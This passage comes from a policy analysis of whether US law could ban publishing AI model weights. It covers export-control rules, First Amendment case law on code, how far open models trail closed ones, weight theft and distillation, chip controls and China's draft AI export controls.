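This could easily happen again. A company that depends on the government's goodwill has good reason to negotiate, and the government can withdraw a letter before a judge rules on it. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government before release. Even a legally doubtful order may therefore influence other developers.

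### The response abroad

President Macron gave his warning about an American off switch at a G7 lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He said that sudden cut-offs would hurt both the American companies and the economies that relied on them. Other suppliers had an interest in agreeing with him. On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any business could download and use regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free of the risk of export controls.

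Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. The advertising may well have been a response, but training a model like GLM-5.2 takes time, so Z.ai must have been preparing the release long before Lutnick wrote his letter. The American defence contractor Palantir also urged customers abroad to consider open-weight models, which shows that the argument appealed to more than Chinese developers. None of these announcements shows how many customers switched.

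The usage figures do not show it either. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its leading models in 2026. But Chinese models already had 61% of use among the ten most popular models in February, four months before the order. Their share was higher in July, but low prices and the release of Kimi K3 that month could explain the rise. Measuring the order's effect would require comparing foreign customers' use just before and just after 12 June, and allowing for prices and new releases.

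The documented harm was to people who lost access, such as Legion's developers and the British testers. A customer already running an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept using it. This is evidence that downloaded weights protect users from a sudden cut-off, though it does not show that an open model would have been good enough to replace Fable.

The episode also shows an advantage of closed models. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours, add a filter and return the repaired version to everyone, which it could not have done if it had published the weights on 9 June. Commerce would have had to act before publication to stop an open model from spreading, and neither the order nor Legion's lawsuit tested whether it has that power.

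## Can US law forbid the publication of weights?

A ban on publishing model weights would face two legal obstacles. The EAR exclude most published material, but BIS wrote that exclusion and could probably amend it. The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a more serious obstacle because it binds Congress as well as BIS. No court appears to have ruled on whether that protection covers weights.

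### How publication takes a file outside the rules

The exclusion is in the EAR's *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR), under which unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Someone can do this by posting it on a public website, putting it in an open library, or handing it out freely at a conference that anyone can attend. A researcher may also send a dataset or an algorithm to foreign co-authors or journal editors, as long as she intends it to become public if the journal accepts the work.

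The condition about restrictions leaves some doubt about models whose developers make users apply for access or limit what they may do with the file. A BIS lawyer could argue that such a model is not fully published. That argument seems weak when thousands of strangers have the file, but a company with a restrictive licence takes a small legal risk.

Two kinds of published material remain under BIS's control:

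- Encryption software generally stays under the EAR, unless its source code is also public and meets further conditions.
- Files for making a gun or its main parts stay under the EAR if someone posts them online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

The encryption exception dates from the 1990s, when the government classed strong encryption as a munition. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* recounts how President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to Commerce's control in November 1996. Commerce's exclusion for published software would have exempted any encryption program that someone put online, so the department did not apply it to encryption. Its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still said that its guidance on publication did not cover the encryption software it had taken over. Clinton's order justified the exception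 by citing what the software could do rather than any information it conveyed.

The exception is now quite mild. Developers can publish open-source encryption freely if it uses standard methods, and if it doesn't, they must send the government its web address. But the exception establishes that the government can remove a category of software from the exclusion.

### Could BIS write an exception for weights?

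BIS could probably add weights as a third exception without asking Congress. It added the gun files by an ordinary rule in January 2020, and ECRA does not require the government to exempt published material from export controls. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2025) says Congress deliberately wrote the Act in broad terms so that agencies could deal with emerging technologies.

The gun exception would be the better one to copy, because it covers only files that a machine can use directly and leaves people free to publish descriptions of the same gun. A similar rule for weights could cover ready-to-run files for models above some level of capability and exempt research papers.

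BIS would also have to make posting a file count as exporting it. The encryption rules do this by treating software as exported when someone puts it online without adequate precautions against foreign downloads. Without a similar provision, a developer could say that it had published only in the United States. Even with one, BIS could not stop a developer from handing out copies on portable drives only to American citizens, because nothing would leave the country or reach a foreign person. Congress would have to pass a law to ban that.

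ECRA's special procedure for emerging technologies requires public notice and an assessment of how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. Cremean thinks most controls on AI software do badly on these criteria. She also expects courts to uphold BIS's decisions, as they usually have in export cases. ECRA exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal rules, so a developer would mostly have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

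In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) is less confident about the government's chances and believes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left it only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Two recent decisions could weaken BIS's position. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. A developer would also point out that the ENFORCE Act, which would have given BIS clear authority over AI models, never became law.

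BIS therefore has a good chance of defending an exception for a few very capable models, but a worse chance of defending one for all weights. A new statute would settle whether BIS has the authority, but a court would still have to decide whether the restriction was constitutional.

### Why the Berman Amendment would not protect publishers

The president can also restrict dealings with foreigners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions. The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and broadened in 1994, bars him from using this power against "informational materials" such as books, films and recordings, whatever their format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the amendment when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Weights might also qualify as informational materials. Harvard Law Review notes that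 Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the Anthropic order, made this argument about Fable.

The amendment limits only the president's powers under IEEPA. ECRA is a separate statute that grants its own powers, and it has no equivalent exemption. This difference mattered less for most of the years between 1994 and 2018, when the previous export statute had lapsed and presidents used IEEPA to keep the EAR in force. Since ECRA took over that role, developers facing a BIS rule on weights have not been able to rely on the amendment for protection.

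Section 734.7 serves a similar purpose, as Harvard Law Review observes, but it gives publishers less security. BIS can amend its own regulation, while only Congress can repeal the Berman Amendment.

### The free-speech argument

A developer who challenged a publication ban under the First Amendment would have to defend three claims:

1. Publishing weights is speech.
2. Making people get a licence before they publish is a prior restraint, which means that the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.
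3. The government's reasons are not good enough to justify the restriction.

How strong the government's reasons must be depends on whether weights are speech. If they are not, almost any rational reason is enough. If the government restricts speech because of its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. Laws rarely survive this test, as an explainer in Lawfare notes.

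Intermediate scrutiny falls between these, and courts often use it when an act both expresses something and does something. The standard version comes from the case of David O'Brien, a protester who burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse in 1966. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* explains that the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government had punished him for destroying the card, not for his message. Under the *O'Brien* test, the government must be acting within its powers and pursuing an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

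### What the courts decided about computer code

Five disputes over code and design files come closest to the question about weights.

| Case | What the dispute was about | Result | Force today |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn v. Department of State* (1996) | Encryption programs on a floppy disk | The government won | A lower-court ruling; the appeals court sent the case back without deciding the speech question |
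| *Bernstein* (1999) | An encryption program and a paper about it | The publisher won | None as precedent, because the appeals court withdrew its opinion |
| *Junger v. Daley* (2000) | Encryption programs on a professor's website | The court held that source code is protected, but did not decide whether the control was lawful | Binding in four states, including Ohio and Michigan |
| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) | A program that unlocks DVDs | The court held that code is protected, but upheld the ban | Binding in three states, including New York |
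| *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016) | Files for printing guns | The publisher failed to get a temporary block on the control | Says little about speech |

In *Karn*, the State Department let an engineer export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but decided that a disk with the same programs needed a licence. The judge assumed that the First Amendment covered the programs and still upheld the decision. He accepted that the government was worried about how easily foreigners could use the disk, not about the ideas on it.

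A developer of a large model could not get around a ban by publishing a book. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in four bits, so each could appear as a single printed character. At 5,000 characters a page, the book would have

2.8 × 10¹² / 5,000 = 5.6 × 10⁸ pages

or 560 million, and nobody could learn anything by reading them.

Supporters of open code cite *Bernstein* more than any other case. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the State Department refused to let Bernstein share either the program or his academic paper about it. The district court ruled for Bernstein and was willing to protect even compiled object code. The appeals panel protected only source code, because cryptographers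 use it to explain ideas precisely to each other, as economists use graphs. It expressly left object code undecided.

The appeals court then agreed to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein says the State Department settled with Bernstein, while SAN reports that the case ended years later on a technicality, after regulators had loosened the rules. The appeals court never issued a final ruling. Its territory includes California, where most of the large American AI developers are based, so they lost the precedent that would have helped them most.

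*Junger* produced a lasting ruling that source code is protected because it is an expressive way to exchange ideas about programming. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that this reasoning would protect too much. As Rozenshtein recounts the objection, a padlock is also the best way to explain how that padlock works, but nobody thinks handing one over is speech.

In *Corley*, the court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the DVD program because the order targeted what the program did. Developers sometimes cite only the first part of that ruling. Together, these decisions give code some protection, but they do not stop the government from restricting it for its effects.

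### The gun files

In 2013, the Texas group Defense Distributed posted files for printing a plastic pistol, and the State Department told it to take them down. The group sued, arguing that the department was restraining its speech. In 2016, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the export control during the lawsuit. Two of the three judges thought the possible harm to national security outweighed the group's interest in publishing, without deciding whether the files were speech. The third judge dissented, citing *Corley*.

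In 2018 the federal government agreed to let Defense Distributed publish files for 3D-printing guns, and several states sued to stop it. In 2020 the Commerce Department took over most export controls on guns. Its regulations generally exempt published material, but it wrote an exception, now in section 734.7, that keeps control of gun files posted online if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine. Model weights are similar to these files because people mostly use them by loading them into a machine. The exception therefore seems the closest precedent for restricting weights, although the Supreme Court has never decided whether it is constitutional.

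### Are weights speech?

Some supporters of First Amendment protection treat publishing weights as the developer's expression. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Mozilla and others warned the Commerce Department that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". In its own comments, CDT (2024) said more cautiously that the government might have to tailor its rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the amendment limits restrictions on both publishing and using open models.

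TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies on a right to editorial control and a right to information. For the first, it compares developers to editors. Developers choose the training data and reward some answers over others, so a model reflects many human judgements even though nobody picks its weights. The Supreme Court gave the editorial argument some support in 2024 when it treated a social media company's selection of posts as expression. But Justice Barrett doubted in a separate opinion that the selection would still count as expression if the company left the judgement to an AI.

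The right to receive information belongs to the people who want the model, so it does not depend on who, if anyone, is speaking through the weights. The Supreme Court relied on this right in 1965 when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In a 2011 case about pharmacy records, the Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. A file of numbers might count as speech on that view, even if no person can read it.

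Rozenshtein answers that weights are above all instructions to a machine, and that even an expert cannot read them as a programmer reads source code. He concedes that scientific data can also be unreadable, but says people publish weights mainly so that computers can perform a task, not to describe the world. He would still protect the source code and research papers behind a model.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 essay about a California safety bill, similarly argues that weights carry no particular message a reader could understand, because no human writes them. It treats general-purpose models as tools for expression, which get some protection but less than speech itself. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) argues that a model's answers are not speech either, because they express the views of neither the developer nor the user.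 In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

The comparison with a tool seems right for the file itself, but it does not make a ban easy to defend. Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. He considered this a minor problem in 2024 because most people used closed models or hosted access. It is a bigger problem now because many companies build on open models, and hosts need the weights before they can offer access.

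The harm the government wants to prevent also matters. If an AI agent breaks into a network, the harm comes from what the software does, as with a program that unlocks DVDs. But a model that teaches someone to grow a virus causes harm through information that a person reads and understands. A rule against such a model looks more like a restriction on content, which could bring strict scrutiny. Another Lawfare essay, which argues for stronger protection, advises lawmakers to be precise about which part of an AI system they are regulating.

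A court could avoid much of this debate by assuming that the First Amendment applies. The judge in *Karn* did so and then upheld the control under intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in January 2025, when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American platforms. A judge in a case about model weights would probably prefer this approach to deciding what billions of numbers express.

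### A licence with safeguards

If weights receive some First Amendment protection, courts will view a licensing system with more suspicion than a law that punishes harmful releases afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set out what a system of advance permission needs. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, it must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. Later cases also require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse permission because they dislike the speaker. The *Bernstein* panel objected to the encryption rules largely because they lacked such safeguards.

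BIS's ordinary licensing would do badly on this test. Applicants bear the burden of persuading the agency, sometimes against a presumption of denial, and BIS can use an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement without giving public reasons. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House task force on superintelligence, has said the administration will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". A developer could quote that in court as evidence that officials use licensing to reward obedience.

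Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible for a government that wants licensing, because the system would have a better chance of surviving if a court later ruled that weights were speech. Applicants would still have had a fair process if the court ruled otherwise. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, finds that the Constitution significantly limits how the government can govern dangerous AI.

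The deadline required by *Freedman* suits films better than weights. If a censor misses it, the film can normally be shown, and the harm from one showing is limited. If BIS missed a deadline on a model that could help someone make a weapon, nobody could undo the release. Officials would want the developer to wait until they finish, but then they could suppress a model by delaying. A workable system would probably need a longer deadline than film censors got, and judges able to review classified tests quickly.

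### Does the government's interest justify a ban?

Preventing a biological attack or the sabotage of a power grid is clearly an important interest, but it is harder to show that a ban would help. In a 1994 case about cable television, the Supreme Court said that even under intermediate scrutiny the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will materially reduce them. A model's marginal risk therefore matters to whether a ban is constitutional. If anyone can already download Kimi K3, the government will struggle to justify a ban on a weaker American model, unless it can point to something only the American model can do.

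The Nation (2025) called the TikTok ruling very good news for AI regulation, and the ruling does show that the Court will accept national security concerns even when a law affects an app that millions of Americans use to communicate. But Congress had passed that law specifically for foreign-controlled apps, and TikTok's owner could have complied by selling the app. A ban on publishing weights would leave an American developer no comparable way to keep publishing.

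Prior restraints are harder to defend. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after other people published similar information. Some judges may view a model that explains weapons as similar to the bomb article, but that case also shows how quickly a ban loses its justification once the material is available elsewhere.

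Judges often defer to the government on security, though less when it seems to be punishing an opinion. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* reports that one court ruled that the government violated Anthropic's free-speech rights by labelling it a supply-chain risk after it spoke out about military uses of AI. In a related case, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label, citing deference to military decisions during the conflict with Iran. Neither court ruled on weights, but a developer that could show officials were blocking its model because of the developer's politics would have a much stronger case than one that argued only that the model is code.

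### Three releases

Suppose a university posts a small model so that other researchers can check the results of a paper. Section 734.7 covers the posting, and a separate EAR exclusion for fundamental research may cover the work before that. If BIS abolished both protections for weights of every size, the university would probably win in court. The government could show little danger from a model weaker than hundreds that people have already downloaded. The university could argue that the weights are part of a scientific exchange, because other researchers need them to repeat the experiment. A judge could rule for the university on the ground that the rule restricted far more than it needed to, without deciding whether weights in general are speech.

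The hardest case to predict is a company that wants to publish a frontier model, which it is free to do today. If BIS adopted a rule against releasing such models, whether it survived a court challenge would depend on how it was written and the evidence behind it. The government's case would be strong if tests showed that the model could carry out serious cyberattacks that no available model could, and if the company could get a quick hearing. The same 2024 Lawfare essay argues that the First Amendment would allow a safety rule even if no developer could yet meet it, much as a ban on fires in a dry year is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. The essay adds that a regulator who rejected every safety certificate without reading it would be breaking the law.

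A ban on publishing the weights of every model trained with more than a certain number of operations would be hard to defend in court if the government could not say what those models do. Training operations are easy to count, but the count is weak evidence of harm, and under intermediate scrutiny the government would have to show how the two are connected. The ban would be even harder to defend if officials could exempt companies they liked.

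Suppose an American company wants to send the weights of a closed model to one buyer abroad. BIS no longer has a specific control on such weights, but it could restore entry 4E091 by rule or send the company a letter. The exclusion for published material would not apply, because the company is keeping the weights secret from everyone else. The company would also find it hard to argue that a confidential sale contributes to public debate, and the foreign buyer has no First Amendment rights outside the United States.

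A fairly close precedent is *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), in which a company had sent missile-related technical data to a French firm without a licence. The appeals court for California and its neighbours held that the First Amendment allowed the government to require a licence, but only if the exporter knew or had reason to know that the data was for weapons. It ordered a new trial on that point. A control on closed weights would be legally safest if it also took account of the buyer's likely use of them.

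A court is therefore very unlikely to strike down the control on closed weights on free-speech grounds. A ban on publishing small research models would very probably fail. For frontier models, a narrow rule with good evidence and quick judicial review has a reasonable chance of surviving, but a broad ban is more likely to be struck down than upheld. The two judgements about frontier models are much less certain, because they rest on cases about source code, gun files and a social media app, and the Supreme Court has never decided how far computer code counts as speech.

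A definite answer may take years. *Bernstein*, *Karn* and the Legion suit all ended without a final appellate ruling on the main question, after the government had changed or withdrawn its restrictions. Until a court decides, a company might keep its weights private rather than risk criminal penalties, even if its lawyers think it would probably win.

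## Would a ban keep capability from rivals?

Even a lawful ban on publishing weights could only delay a rival, because other developers keep releasing models. A rival that can't get an American model will use the best substitute available, either an open-weight model from another country or one it has trained itself. The delay can't be longer than the banned model's lead over that substitute.

### Three cases

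Let *L* be the number of months until the best available substitute matches the banned model. Then

delay ≤ max(0, *L*)

If the American model is already behind the best Chinese open model, *L* is negative and the ban delays nobody. If it is four months ahead, the ban delays a rival by at most four months, and if it is eight months ahead, by at most eight.

The delay shrinks if the rival distils the American model, speeds up its own progress, or steals the weights. The table subtracts the effect of each in turn. It is an original calculation based on assumed numbers, not a published estimate.

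| Expected delay, in months | US model behind | Four months ahead | Eight months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Distillation lets the rival catch up in three-quarters of the time | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| The rival's own research saves another month | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| There is also a one-in-four chance that it steals the weights after one month | 0 | 1.75 | 4 |

The last row is an average. With an eight-month lead, for example, it is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4 months.

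These deductions are fair only if leaks get worse. Any past distillation or theft helped Chinese developers get as close as they are, so a lead measured from past releases already reflects it, and subtracting it again would count it twice. If American companies got better at stopping distillation, their lead might grow, and a ban would then achieve more.

A ban on publication also has no effect on models that developers would keep closed anyway, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their best models. It would affect only American models that would otherwise be published, and these have not always been ahead of their rivals. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, scores 140.8 on this index, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, published eleven days earlier, scores 145.8. The uncertainty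 ranges overlap, but these scores don't suggest that banning gpt-oss would have kept any general ability from a rival.

The four- and eight-month cases would arise if an American company wanted to publish a model close to the frontier. They also apply when a company wants to send closed weights abroad.

### How far behind the best open models are

The best closed models are American and the best open ones are Chinese, so the gap between closed and open models is a rough measure of the American lead. On Epoch AI's index, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the average gap at three months.

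CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, has found longer lags. In spring 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

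CAISI gets these figures with item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On its scale, a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger would solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI then finds the American model with the closest score and compares release dates.

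In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that leading open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Newer figures do not show a smaller gap. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months on cyber and a September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, in which open models trailed by about seven months.

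| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
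| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from the length of the tasks. AISI gave the models 70 short cyber tasks with five attempts at each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. V4 Pro did worse on it than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at cyber tasks even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The scores also don't show whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan.

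How far GLM-5.2 appears to trail US models also depends on the benchmark. On a public test of graduate-level science, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, which is much more capable on most other tests. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Nearly every good model now does well on the science test, so it barely distinguishes between them. Developers also can't train on the private test's questions, because they have never seen them. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

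A more basic problem is that most of these figures look backwards. In a comparison based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines the gap as

gap = *D* − *T*

where *D* is the open model's release date and *T* is the date when a closed model first scored as high. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. An official deciding whether to ban the release of a model like Fable would need to know how long others will take to reach 60, and nobody can measure that in advance. Epoch AI's figures raise the same difficulty. Its average lag of four months corresponds to eight points on the index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

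The backward-looking figures are least useful just after a jump in capability. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match them. When CAISI tested how well models could turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. If Epoch counted its six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release in late summer, that model had only reached the level of early 2026, and the April models had kept their lead for about four months.

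Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable range for the lead in general ability. The lead in a particular dangerous skill may be temporarily longer after a jump in capability.

### Theft

A rival that steals a closed model's weights gets everything a download would have given it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into computers, and describes five levels of security. The highest level is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND thought reaching it would take years of work and help from government agencies.

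The size of the file gives little protection. A model as large as Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, so over a connection of 100 megabits a second a thief could copy it in

1.4 × 10¹² × 8 / 10⁸ = 112,000 seconds

or about 31 hours. A company might notice that much data leaving, which is why slow, closely watched connections are a useful defence.

Attackers can also now get help from AI. Without human help, GLM-5.2 got about as far through AISI's simulated network as the best closed model of the previous November. That network had no defenders watching it, and a frontier laboratory is much better protected, so the result does not show that a model could steal weights on its own.

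Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can reliably estimate the probability that model weights will be stolen, because a successful thief has reason to keep quiet and the victim may not know. A publication ban would not improve a laboratory's security, and it might make a break-in more attractive by ending free downloads of weights.

### Distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are one company's allegations against its competitors. If they are accurate, the money involved was small. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per answer, 16 million answers come to 16 billion tokens. At the $25 per million that Claude Opus 4.6 cost at the time, that is

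16,000 × $25 = $400,000

Sixteen billion tokens is also less than 0.05% of the text that Alibaba used to train Qwen3. Developers would use such answers late in training, to teach a model how to reason or use tools. The answers may therefore have a disproportionately large effect, though how many months they save is unknown.

A student model can learn only from a teacher that is already on sale, so distillation is better at shortening a lag than at ending it. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits than at other tasks. One plausible reason is that American providers block many requests for exploits, so a developer distilling their models would get few good answers. GLM-5.2 does not fit this explanation well, because CAISI found it closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall.

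A ban on publishing weights would not stop rivals from distilling a model through hosted access. Publishing the weights would make distillation easier, though, because the distiller could see the probability of every possible next token as well as the token the model chose, and no provider could close the distiller's account. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* gives fear of distillation as one reason the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models.

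Some officials wanted to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Tech Policy Press reports that such suggestions set off the industry's campaign in July. The restrictions might punish the companies involved, but they would not take away any capability those companies may have gained.

### Where export controls can still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step that a rival cannot easily avoid and a government can police.

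Once a model's weights are published, anyone with a copy can pass it on, so their spread can't be controlled. Before publication, the developer holds the only copies, and the US government can block their release if the developer is within its reach. It could stop Nvidia but not Moonshot from posting a model. Hosted access offers weaker control. The provider can refuse customers, but the alleged 24,000 accounts suggest that a determined customer can easily pretend to be someone else.

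Chips are the most promising target for export controls because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. When the Biden administration's rule on chips and weights came out, Janet Egan explained on a Lawfare podcast that the government was betting on how narrow this supply chain is. A control on chips also affects every model, including those that Chinese companies train themselves, while a ban on American weights affects only those weights.

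The evidence that chip controls hold Chinese developers back is mixed. ChinaTalk (2026), citing Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch's very rough estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, is 25 times as high, at 5 × 10²⁶. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than seven months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index, 148.2 to 147.4. Its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/86 of Grok 4's total. Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient, and Kimi may have benefited from distillation, but a shortage of chips did not prevent Moonshot from catching up with Grok 4.

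Chip controls have had loopholes too. In June 2026, ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* discussed a loophole for overseas subsidiaries that the government had just rushed to close, and another, still open, involving foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs). The November rule on remote access addresses a third. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* doubts that chip controls can be enough, because a Chinese model released in June was reportedly trained on Chinese chips. It adds that the model may match Mythos on cybersecurity, but CAISI's results contradict that if the model is GLM-5.2.

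Even leaky chip controls limit how many copies of a model a rival can run and how many experiments its researchers can try. BIS wanted to control weights as well in 2025 because a rival that obtains a finished model needs no chips to train it. Chip controls can also help a ban work, because slowing Chinese training lengthens the lead that any delay from a ban depends on.

### China's draft export controls

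The delay also depends on how long Chinese companies keep publishing their best models. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the list of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country.

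The most important entry for open weights covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and important intermediate versions. A company would need a licence to export it if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- the model is at a "global leading" level.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to have met the first condition by 20 October, while four met the second, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The size condition catches models like K3 that a count of operations would probably miss, but a developer could avoid it by keeping a model just under two trillion.

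The third condition could cover many more models. A model meets it by ranking in the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or number of calls, among other things. The draft does not specify whose rankings count. DeepSeek has no model above two trillion parameters, but its models are so heavily used that a successor might qualify by its number of calls alone.

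Other entries depend on training data or purpose. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the proposed prohibitions, which include models offered as services after training on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and some AI tools for generating malicious code. Models trained on "important data", the next category down, would need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, describes an exception when such data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the company meets several other conditions. The firm notes that exporting the weights could need a licence even if the data never leave China.

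Published models get gentler treatment than these conditions suggest.

| What a Chinese company does with a model that meets one of the three conditions | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves weights online that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Licence needed, but the ministry proposes to grant it automatically |
| Licenses private weights to a foreign company | Licence needed |
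| Sells hosted access | Outside the controls for certain services |

An automatic licence would put little burden on a developer, but the developer would have to tell the government before publishing. The government could also stop granting licences automatically later without building a new system. Thorbecke makes a similar point about the whole proposal in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

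The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final list is in force, companies must register exports of the 40 technologies beforehand, including exports already under way. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registering is different from getting a licence. Registration is required when a company sells technology abroad, licenses it to foreign users, or comes under foreign control, and in other situations the ministry may specify. It is less clear whether posting weights on a public website counts. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

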